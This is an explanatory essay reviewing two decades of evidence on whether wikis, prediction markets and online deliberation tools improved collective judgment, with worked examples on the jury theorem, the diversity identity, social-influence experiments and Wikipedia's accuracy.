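# Did two decades of online deliberation tools improve collective judgment?

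## What was predicted, and how collective judgment is measured

Online deliberation tools are websites and programs that let many people contribute to one shared answer, such as an encyclopedia article, a forecast or a set of recommendations to a city council. They include wikis, which anyone can edit; prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens; opinion-mapping platforms such as Polis, which place participants near others who voted similarly on short statements; crowd fact-checking, in which users of a social network rate notes on each other's posts; and organised discussion. Since the mid-2000s, advocates of each tool have argued that it makes large groups judge better. Two decades of use have produced enough measurements to try to test that claim.

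Collective judgment here means an answer, forecast or recommendation that a group produces through some procedure. Some procedures aggregate answers that people give separately, using a rule such as an average, a vote or a market price. Others use deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons before they form or revise their judgments. Wikis combine elements of both.

Both ideas are older than the internet, but collecting judgments from strangers became easier around the turn of the century. Wikipedia opened in January 2001, and Google was running an internal prediction market by 2005. One paper from 2000 and several books and statements from 2004 to 2009 contain six predictions about the effects of this change that are specific enough to check.

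### Six predictions

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler expected open editing to produce reliable reference works, and similar methods to succeed across much of information and culture. In *Peer Production and Sharing*, a chapter of his book *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler (2006) argued that Wikipedia is reliable because it is easy to repair. The software stores every version of a page, displays each change and lets anyone restore an earlier text, so undoing damage takes less effort than causing it. In his main example, Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, complained in November 2004 that Wikipedia gave Alexander Hamilton's birth year as 1755, although biographers are unsure whether he was born in 1755 or 1757. Volunteers corrected the date within hours and cleaned up the rest of the article in about a week. Benkler concluded that Wikipedia was "in the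 long term, a robust model of reasonably reliable information". The example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a public attack by a well-known editor is likely to draw volunteers to a page, and the example doesn't show how long errors survive in articles that nobody attacks.

Besides encyclopedias, Benkler cited NASA's Clickworkers project, which invited the public to mark craters on maps of Mars. Visitors made more than 1.9 million entries in six months. The project relied purely on aggregation, with software averaging the overlapping marks and no shared text for visitors to argue over. According to the project's own analysis, the result was almost indistinguishable from an experienced geologist's work.

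Economists made a parallel claim for markets. If a contract pays one dollar when a candidate wins and trades at 70 cents, its price implies a probability of 70%, and anyone who thinks that too low can expect to profit by buying. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, cited early evidence that racetrack odds improved on racetrack experts, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, election markets beat opinion polls, and markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. He attributed the markets' advantage to the traders who set the price. In the election markets, traders as a whole tended to expect their own candidate to win, but those who posted the standing offers invested twice as much as the rest, made a sixth as many errors and showed no bias on average. He also noted that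 prices overstate the chances of long shots where the operator takes a large cut, as in racetrack pools, and that no study had yet compared markets directly with academic-style bodies such as expert committees.

The best-known endorsement of prediction markets is *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007), in which twenty-five scholars, including Daniel Kahneman, wrote that using the markets as forecasting tools "could substantially improve decision making". Enthusiasts gradually came to hold a stronger expectation, that accuracy would rise as trading grew. Hanson thought that a busier market was harder for one person to manipulate, but also that a handful of people betting play pennies every few weeks could already pool information well. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal market, recalled in Asterisk (2026) that optimists, himself included, had argued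 for decades that better markets and more bettors would bring more accuracy, and with it a new level of foresight for everyone.

Hanson also wanted institutions to act on the prices, and he described four degrees of reliance. Officials could consult a market about a single quantity, such as next year's budget surplus. They could ask it about the consequences of a decision. An agency could bind itself to the answer, for example by moving interest rates whenever the market clearly favoured a change. Or market estimates could decide legislation as a whole, an arrangement he named futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, "GDP+", and a proposal would become law when an approved market clearly estimated that it would raise expected GDP+. To obtain that estimate, traders would bet on GDP+ both on the condition that the proposal passed and on the condition that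 it failed, and the organiser would call off the bets whose condition did not come about. (Economists dispute whether the gap between two such prices measures the policy's effect.)

Hanson asked readers only for enough confidence in the scheme to justify prototypes, and was not predicting that governments would adopt it. He compared himself to an engineer, who will happily work on an idea with a 5% chance of success if the payoff is thirty times the cost. *Futarchy*, a short manifesto on his website, calls the scheme an "as yet untried" form of government. Experience can test only a more modest part of the idea, which is whether organisations that have market forecasts come to rely on them.

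Early writers on e-democracy expected the web to let large, mixed publics debate public issues and even vote on them, and the most hopeful looked for agreement that governments could act on. Beth Noveck, the legal scholar behind the patent-review site Peer-to-Patent, had different hopes for online participation and thought this approach had already failed. In *The Single Point of Failure*, a chapter of her book *Wiki Government* (2009), she dismissed deliberation as "toothless". Her example was a 2002 event at which 4,500 New Yorkers in person and 800 online discussed the first designs for the World Trade Center site. Their criticism made the front page of the *New York Times* and officials dropped the designs, but nobody invited the participants to help with the new ones.

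She herself predicted that much smaller groups would be useful. Volunteers who know something about a question would select themselves, work on it together online and pass their findings to the officials responsible. She wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency does not need 100,000 people to work on mercury, and that a few dozen experts and enthusiasts will do. In another excerpt from the book, *Book of the Week (2): Towards collaborative democracy* (2009), she also distinguished this approach from prediction markets, which pool individual responses, whereas her volunteers divide up tasks and roles. Projects like Peer-to-Patent therefore test her prediction, while consultations with thousands of participants test the older hope.

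The remaining two predictions are warnings. The journalist James Surowiecki, who made the phrase "the wisdom of crowds" famous, argued in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) that groups judge less well as their members influence each other. If some people guess too high and others too low, their mistakes cancel. If everyone has consulted the same source, or each other, the mistakes run in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them. One of his examples came from American football. The economist David Romer used some 700 professional games to work out when a team on its last attempt should try to keep the ball and when it should kick it away. In the first quarters, he found 1,100 plays on which trying was the better choice, and the teams kicked on 992 of them. Surowiecki blamed imitation among coaches. Romer suspected an aversion to risk, which would produce the same pattern without any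 copying, so the example is better evidence that coaches shared an error than that copying caused it. Experimenters have since tested copying directly.

If Surowiecki was right about independence, the hopes for wikis and markets face a difficulty, since an editor reads the existing text and a trader sees the current price before contributing. But he did not think people should be isolated, because other people's choices carry information and following them is sensible until too many people do it.

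Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar and a signatory of the 2007 statement, predicted that people who already agree will leave a discussion more extreme and more alike than they entered it. He calls this "enclave extremism", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*. One plausible reason is that members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side, so most of the new arguments they hear push them further in the same direction. *Cass Sunstein's Infotopia* (Zuckerman 2006) describes Sunstein's book of that year as a contest between Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather scattered knowledge, and Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate, which Habermas loses.

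Sunstein supported this with an experiment. He and his colleagues gathered liberals from Boulder and, separately, conservatives from Colorado Springs to discuss affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and climate change, and collected their anonymous views before and after. On every issue, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, the like-minded groups became more extreme and their internal diversity "evaporated". Writing on the blog of Oxford University Press, Sunstein granted that such an experiment might seem artificial, because on most days people who agree do not gather to deliberate. His prediction about the internet therefore also assumes that people sort themselves into such groups online. The experiment could not test that assumption, because the researchers had sorted the participants.

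### Two reasons to expect crowds to do well

The optimistic predictions rest on two mathematical results. The older is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, a larger group (keeping the number odd, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

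If each member of a group is independently right with probability *p* = 0.6, all three members of a trio are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 members and about 98% with 101.

By the same arithmetic, a majority can be less accurate than its members. If each member is right only 40% of the time, because the question is misleading or the common belief is false, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A majority also loses its advantage when its members' judgments aren't independent. If all 101 members take their answer from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding another thousand readers of that newspaper doesn't improve its accuracy.

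For numerical guesses there is an identity that the social scientist Scott Page made well known in his book *The Difference*:

**crowd error = average individual error − diversity**

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the squared distances between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the mean of the squared distances between each guess and the group's average. Suppose three people guess that a 100-kilogram crate weighs 90, 105 and 120 kilograms. Their average is 105, so the crowd error is 5² = 25. Their individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their squared distances from 105 are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. Crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity, or 175 − 150 = 25. The table adds two variations.

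| | Guesses | Group average | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guesses | 90, 105, 120 | 105 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| Two members drift towards the highest guess | 110, 115, 120 | 115 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225 |
| A wild guess replaces the middle one | 90, 120, 165 | 125 | 1,575 | 950 | 625 |

The identity is algebra, so it holds however people behave, as long as the group takes a plain average and error is squared. Diversity is never negative, so the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average of its members' squared errors. Surowiecki's stronger claim, that a group will consistently do better than most of the people in it, does not follow. The last row is a counterexample, because the average is off by 25 kilograms while two of the three members are off by only 10 and 20. Even in the first row, the crowd does no better than the person who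 said 105.

The identity gives competence and diversity equal weight. The wild guess multiplies diversity by six, but it also multiplies the crowd error by twenty-five. Noveck quoted Page's slogan "Diversity trumps ability" as a mathematical truth, but the slogan comes from a separate result of Page's about teams searching for solutions, which has its own conditions. Surowiecki was more careful, and wrote that a diverse group of thoroughly uninformed people will not outdo an expert.

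Copying is not always harmful, and its effect depends on whom people copy. If all three people adopt the guess of 105, diversity falls to zero, the average individual error falls to 25, and the crowd error does not change.

### Four standards for a good result

The four standards that matter here are accuracy, quality of process, participants' satisfaction and uptake. A group can succeed by one and fail by another, and people arguing about online tools often switch between them.

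Accuracy is how closely a group's answer matches a ground truth, a fact that someone can establish independently of the group. For example, an expert can check an encyclopedia article, and an election result shows whether a forecast was right. Benkler's prediction, Surowiecki's warning and the claim that markets beat polls all concern accuracy.

A single probability forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event given a 30% chance can happen without the forecaster being wrong. One can instead check calibration over many forecasts, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Surowiecki's example is weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days for which forecasters announce a 30% chance.

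The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 60% to one that does not, and 10% to another that does not. The gaps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.137. Lower is better: a perfect record scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula also counts the gap for the event's not happening, which doubles every figure, and some forecasting studies still use it.)

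Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second a better score of 0.09, because only the second distinguishes the days when people are likely to need an umbrella.

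Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who answers only easy ones will score well, so Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, compared similar markets on a single platform over time rather than ranking platforms against each other. A market price also keeps changing until the question settles, so the analyst must choose when to read it. Schwarz used the prices 7, 30 and 90 days before the question settled.

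Quality of process concerns how a group reached its answer. *Reason against the machine?* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of large deliberation platforms, lists the ideals that scholars more or less agree on. Participants should be diverse, equal and free from coercion, and they should respect each other and give reasons for their views. These ideals are harder to meet in large groups. One estimate in the review is that every 20 users need a human moderator, and in a discussion among thousands of people, few have time to explain a view and hear a reply. A large consultation can therefore do well on inclusion but poorly on reason-giving, and even one that meets every ideal can reach a false conclusion.

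Satisfaction is what participants report about the experience, such as whether they found it fair or would take part again. Organisers can measure it easily with a questionnaire, though often only among those who stayed to the end. It is a poor guide to accuracy, because a group may be satisfied with a discussion in which nobody dissented. The psychologist Irving Janis, whose work Surowiecki retells, studied the planning of the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and argued that close-knit groups come out of their meetings more convinced than ever that they are right.

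Uptake is the effect of a group's output on what an institution then decides. Hanson's proposals and both versions of the hope for online participation depend on it, though Noveck's argument also requires the resulting decisions to be better. She criticised advocates of deliberation for judging democracy by the equality of its inputs rather than by its outputs. Uptake is hard to establish because it requires some idea of what officials would have done anyway. In the World Trade Center case, the designs were dropped shortly after the public attacked them, but Noveck still suspected the development corporation of using the event to look responsive. Accuracy does not guarantee uptake either. Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote that the site had produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional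 impact".

Many of the questions governments ask the public involve values, and the answers can't be scored for accuracy. No future event will settle how much economic growth a country should give up for more leisure, and no expert can look up the answer. Some philosophers hold that such questions have correct answers, but even if they are right, nobody has an independent record of those answers to score a group against. The jury theorem doesn't help either, because there is no way to tell whether members are more often right than wrong.

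Hanson built futarchy around this division, with voters choosing the goals and bettors estimating how to reach them. In practice, the two are hard to separate. One of his examples is a market on murder rates with and without a gun control law. Even if its prices proved accurate, a legislature would still have to decide how to weigh lives saved against the freedom to own a gun. Even the formula for GDP+ requires someone to decide how much happiness, health and inequality count.

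Sunstein's prediction needs the same care, because the Colorado results measure only a change in opinion and a loss of disagreement. A before-and-after survey can show that a group became more extreme by moving from mild to firm support for civil unions, but it can't show whether the group became less right. Climate change is the only topic on which the groups' views could also have been checked against the facts, because part of that dispute is factual.

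## What happens to a group's accuracy when people see each other's answers

Almost every networked tool shows users some of what other people think before they answer. Surowiecki expected this to make groups less accurate, because mistakes that people copy from each other don't cancel out. Since 2011, experimenters have tested this directly by asking questions with known numerical answers, showing people each other's guesses, and letting them revise. The results depend on who influences whom, and on whether accuracy is measured for the group's average or for its individual members.

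Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each. Between rounds, they saw no information about the group's guesses on two questions, the group's average on two, and all 12 guesses on two. The experimenters paid for guesses within 40% of the truth, and paid most for those within 10%, so nobody gained by conforming.

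Seeing each other's guesses sharply narrowed the spread of the students' answers without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. The correct answer, at first near the middle of the range of guesses, ended up closer to its edge, while the students grew more confident. An official who consulted such a group would be wrong to treat either its close agreement or its confidence as a sign of accuracy.

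That is a real danger, but "undermine" is a strong word, because the crowd's error did not rise. By the identity in the previous section, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the individual guesses must have improved on average.

The kind of average matters too. Most students guessed low and a few guessed enormously high. For example, Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838, while the geometric mean, which averages logarithms and so gives very high guesses less weight, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues scored the groups by the geometric mean but showed students the ordinary one. In a footnote, they report that crowd error fell slightly, especially where students saw the average. They attribute this to the mismatch, since seeing the inflated mean led students to raise low guesses towards the truth. With a different set of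 questions, it might have moved their guesses further from the truth.

### Four people and a crate

A small example shows when influence helps. Four people guess that a 100-kilogram crate weighs 60, 70, 80 and 110 kilograms. In an equal network, each sees the group's average, 80, and moves halfway towards it. In a network with a dominant member, that person keeps their guess and the other three move halfway towards it.

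| | Guesses | Group average | Crowd error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone revises | 60, 70, 80, 110 | 80 | 400 | 750 |
| Equal network | 70, 75, 80, 95 | 80 | 400 | 487.5 |
| Equal network, but the most accurate member won't move | 70, 75, 80, 110 | 83.75 | 264 | 506 |
| The member who said 110 dominates | 85, 90, 95, 110 | 95 | 25 | 112.5 |
| The member who said 70 dominates | 65, 70, 75, 90 | 75 | 625 | 712.5 |
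| The member who said 60 dominates | 60, 65, 70, 85 | 70 | 900 | 987.5 |

When everyone is equally open to influence, the group's average answer stays the same and individual answers move closer to it. The average moves closer to the truth only if people with more accurate answers tend to be the ones who resist influence.

When a group has a dominant member, the new average lies halfway between the old average and that member's guess. To improve the group's answer, the dominant guess has to be on the right side of the old average, but it needn't be accurate. If the correct answer is 100 and the group's average is 80, any dominant guess between 80 and 160 brings the average closer to 100. A guess of 150 would move the average to 115, which is an improvement even if 150 was the least accurate guess in the group.

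Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports an experiment on how seeing other people's answers affects a group's accuracy. He ran it with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, and they first published it in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. They put most of the participants in networks of 40, where each person answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in another 13 one randomly chosen member had far more than the rest. The remaining 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

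In the equal networks, the spread of guesses fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but accuracy improved. The typical member's error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their groups' averages did not improve at all. Accuracy improved in the equal networks for the reason in the third row of the table, which is that participants with worse first guesses revised more. This was true even after Becker controlled for their starting further from their neighbours, and the groups in which this tendency was strongest gained most.

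The networks with a hub showed no reliable change overall, because the hub's guess decided the result. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when the hub's guess was on the same side of that average as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he found. That is plausible, but a 10% gain is modest, and it depends on better-informed people being more stubborn, which an organiser can't take for granted.

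Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, named centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. A reanalysis from the same year makes that look too simple. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, combined four experiments with 2,885 participants and asked when unequal influence helps. They model the group's answer as

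**group answer = ω × dominant member's guess + (1 − ω) × plain average**

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides (in the crate example it is ½). If the first guesses cluster fairly evenly around a middle value, equal influence does better. If a few people guess absurdly high, as in Zurich, those few drag the plain average away from the truth. A randomly chosen dominant member is unlikely to be one of them, so giving that person extra weight usually helps. In the experimental data, the shape of the first guesses was enough to reverse the effect of centralisation. An earlier model, in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), had pointed the same way: whether influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is to begin with.

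Almaatouq and colleagues had to assume that any conversation makes influence less equal, since some people talk more or persuade better. Their results are therefore partly about how unequal influence was, which nobody measured. Their approach is still practical, because an organiser can look at the shape of the first guesses without knowing the right answer.

Seeing each other's answers usually makes individuals more accurate, even when the group's average gets worse. Pilgrim and Becker (2024) show this in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*. They also reanalysed six datasets with 2,236 group estimates and found that guesses moved closer together in 90% of them. In the fifth row of the crate table, for example, crowd error rises from 400 to 625 while average individual error falls from 750 to 712.5. Sharing answers is therefore a good way to inform the participants,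 but a riskier way to produce one number for somebody else to use.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

In the experiments by Lorenz and Becker, people exchanged numbers but not reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants talk to each other. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

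The average of four group answers, from 20 people in all, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. Answering a second time doesn't explain the gain, because second guesses on questions the groups had not discussed improved the crowd's average by less than 3%. The groups also did better than each of seven simple rules for combining their five members' first guesses, such as taking the median or following the most confident person.

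Twenty people in discussion groups could beat a crowd of 1,400 because most of the error left in so large a crowd is shared by its members, and discussion reduced this shared error a little. Discussion also pulled the members of each group together and pushed the groups apart, which resembles the polarisation Sunstein warned about. This did no harm here because the groups strayed in different directions, so averaging their answers cancelled much of the difference. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, so the benefit came from combining several groups that had not heard each other.

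When Navajas and colleagues averaged people's final answers, picking each person from a different group gave 26% less error than picking whole groups.

The researchers repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students, and four group answers again beat the average of the whole auditorium. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together. Because the repeat used the same questions, it shows that the result holds for new people but doesn't show whether it holds for new problems. In the auditorium, only 280 of the 946 potential groups handed in complete answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the experiment as one reason for using panels of only three or four human judges, but that doesn't test the finding further.

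### Groups from one political party

None of these questions gave people a political reason to prefer a wrong answer. Becker, Centola and the political scientist Ethan Porter therefore asked Democrats and Republicans about facts on which the parties tend to err in opposite directions, and let people see guesses only from their own side. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), participants answered three times and earned money for accuracy, while a control group revised without seeing other guesses. One topic was the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States, which Democrats tend to underestimate. If the most biased people were also the least willing to revise their answers, they would pull their party's average further from the truth, like the stubborn member in the crate example.

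*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* reports that social influence made politically uniform groups more accurate and brought the two parties' beliefs closer together, even though the parties had no contact with each other. This shows that political uniformity alone isn't enough to make a group's factual beliefs more extreme. It doesn't refute the Colorado experiment, in which like-minded people argued about policies and had no financial reason to be right.

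Small changes in what people see can matter more than who is in the group. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola asked people to read a trend from a NASA climate graph. According to the paper's supplement (2017), some participants saw the average answer of their neighbours in a network with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and others did the same with party logos on the screen. Both sides' answers improved in the mixed networks without logos, and adding the logos weakened the effect.

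The form of the answer also matters. *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020) describes an experiment in which people judged news items, half of them true and half false. Republicans were initially more likely than Democrats to trust the items. When participants shared only yes-or-no verdicts, this gap remained. When they shared probabilities, which showed how sure they were, the gap disappeared, and both groups trusted about half the items, which was the correct rate.

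### Are some groups better at everything?

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported that groups which did well at one kind of task, such as visual puzzles, tended to do well at others, such as brainstorming or negotiating. They summarised this pattern in a single score, which they called a "collective intelligence factor" by analogy with general intelligence in individuals. In their data, the score was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and more strongly related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

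The finding became popular but is not established, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) still cites it as if it were. One statistical problem is that the method will extract a leading factor from almost any set of scores. Suppose groups do five tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*. The leading component then accounts for (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variation. That is 20% when the tasks are uncorrelated and 36% when the correlation is only 0.2, so the share can look respectable even when the tasks are weakly related. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the data in 2017 and argued that the evidence for one general factor was poor, and that a few groups making little effort on any task could have produced much of it.

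Attempts to replicate the work also gave different results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups, and that even turn-taking did not help. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis found no general factor of collective intelligence in groups that worked together through computers, the setting most relevant to online tools.

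Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of many earlier samples. It supported a general factor and found that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Pooling addresses the complaint that single studies were small. It does less to address the complaint about effort, because a group that doesn't try will do badly at everything in every sample. Even if the factor is real, it describes small teams with a fixed membership, and a platform where thousands of strangers come and go has no such team to measure.

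### What estimates and puzzles leave out

Most of these tasks reward honesty. Lorenz and colleagues set payments so that nobody could profit by misleading others, and Becker also paid partisans for being right. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker has called for research on groups whose members instead want to stir up controversy. *When Networks Mislead* (2025) simulates a related problem on a computer. Its independent voters share what they know and become more accurate, while its partisans have an incentive to exaggerate their candidate's quality. In one run, supporters of the weaker candidate ended up picking the better one only about 20% of the time, and more communication did not help them. The incentive to mislead is an assumption of the model, so the simulation shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

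Guesses about calories also tend to scatter, so averaging can cancel out some of the errors. Other questions lead nearly everyone to the same mistake. In a standard puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, although it costs five. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments in which groups answered questions like this, with one compelling wrong answer, and finds that groups whose members see each other's responses can easily go wrong. Participants who first admitted that they were unsure learned more than those who had confidently given the wrong answer. A tool that makes everyone choose an option doesn't show which people were unsure.

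Numerical estimates are also unusually easy to combine. Two people who say 70 and 110 can settle on 90, but two incompatible sentences about a historical event have no midpoint, so someone has to choose which one stays on the page.

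## Editing a shared text: Wikipedia and other wikis

On Wikipedia, readers see what the latest editor wrote until somebody else changes it. A sentence lasts if nobody objects to it, or if the people who object give up or lose the argument. Most of Wikipedia's procedures concern these arguments, including what counts as a good reason and who decides when an argument is over.

### How an edit becomes stable text

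An editor opens a page, changes the wording, types a short reason for the change and saves. On most pages the new version appears at once. Other editors notice it in a public feed of recent changes or on a personal watchlist, and automated programs called bots remove obvious vandalism. By 2009 bots made about 16% of all edits to the English edition, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026). Anyone can revert the change, which restores the earlier version. If nobody does, other editors treat the new wording as accepted.

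De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, follow an October 2010 dispute over the article "Climate change denial". Its first sentence defined the term as attempts to downplay global warming, especially for financial or other sectional interests. One editor thought this stated an accusation about people's motives as fact, and changed the sentence to describe those "said to be" downplaying it. About four hours later another editor reverted the change, explaining in the edit summary that the second sentence already attributed the view to others. The first editor disagreed and took the matter to the talk page, the public discussion page attached to each article.

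Wikipedia editors have a practical reason to take a dispute to the talk page. Anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block, even if they are right.

Editors are supposed to argue about sources on the talk page. The verifiability rule requires that readers can trace information to a reliable published source. The rule against original research bars editors from adding their own findings, so an editor who has measured a river can't use the figure until a reliable publication prints it. The neutrality rule requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. In the climate dispute, an editor who wanted a more "neutral" title for the article was told that neutrality does not mean lending fringe claims more credibility than they have.

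Together these rules require editors to ask what reliable publications have said instead of what is true. Strangers who don't trust each other can check what a publication said, which is probably why the system works as well as it does. But it also means Wikipedia reproduces the errors and omissions of the press and the scholarly literature. Editors also have to agree on which publications are reliable, and they argue about that too.

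If editors can't agree on the talk page, any editor can open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to discuss a specific question. A bot removes the invitation after 30 days. Ideally, an experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then reads it, judges what the consensus is and writes a closing statement. The closer is meant to weigh arguments, although participants sometimes vote.

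Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues examined about 7,000 of these requests, made on the English edition between 2011 and 2017. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, editors formally closed about 57%. Some of the others ended informally because nearly everyone agreed, but about a third of all requests were never resolved. The researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers, who blamed unresolved requests on vague or slanted opening questions, long quarrels that nobody wanted to read, and topics too obscure to interest outsiders. Zhang added that there are too few closers, especially for long and consequential disputes.

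An unresolved request usually leaves the existing text in place, which favours whoever wrote it. Editors can also ask a volunteer to mediate, but few cases reach a verdict of success or failure. Of 2,520 archived cases that De Kock and Vlachos collected, volunteers had closed 2,134 without one, often because the parties hadn't discussed the matter enough first. Mediation succeeded in 237 of the other 386.

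### How accurate are the articles?

In the best-known test, in December 2005, the journal *Nature* sent experts matched articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. It received usable reviews of 42 pairs, all on scientific topics. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also listed 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article.

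In March 2006 Britannica published a long reply, "Fatally Flawed", complaining that *Nature* had sent some reviewers only excerpts. One reviewer saw the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and then marked Britannica down for omissions. Other texts came from Britannica's yearbook or its student edition, and *Nature* had not checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. Britannica also pointed out that, even on *Nature*'s figures, Wikipedia had about a third more inaccuracies.

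*Nature* refused to retract the article, and argued that blind reviewers would be equally careless with both encyclopedias. This reasonably answers the complaint about unchecked criticisms, but is a weaker answer to the complaint about excerpts, because cutting an article creates omissions only in the encyclopedia it came from. The comparison still makes it hard to believe that open editing had produced a bad encyclopedia of science. It doesn't show that the two were equally accurate, and it provides no evidence about articles on history or politics.

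Counting errors at one moment also doesn't show how quickly editors fix them. Benkler had relied on the correction of Alexander Hamilton's birth year, but that came after a public attack on the article. The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a fairer test in 2008 by quietly inserting 36 factual errors into articles about prominent historical philosophers. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that editors removed more than a third within 48 hours, and that a repeat in 2023 gave a similar result. Magnus then removed the remaining errors himself, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

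Some errors last for years. Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* describes a 2025 study of 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted. In 71.6% of cases, an editor had cited the paper either before its retraction or afterwards without mentioning the retraction. These citations stayed for a median of 1,344 days, more than three and a half years. Correction was faster where there were signs of human attention. A retraction doesn't change the Wikipedia page, so an editor watching the page for bad edits sees no sign of it.

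*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia are contradicted elsewhere in it. The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy, each a short statement with one piece of information. Their system, CLAIRE, used a language model to search the rest of Wikipedia for passages that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample.

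In one contradiction from their wider collection, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article gives a birth date in 1902, which would make him 34. Many contradictions are smaller. Of 331 that the researchers collected separately from important articles, 23% involved numbers, often years, that differed by one.

Semnani and colleagues estimate that their method would detect inconsistencies in 3.3% of facts across the whole encyclopedia, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts. They write "at least" 3.3% because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions, but the share their method would detect could itself be below 3.3%. The headline in the editors' newsletter, "At least 80 million", is therefore too strong.

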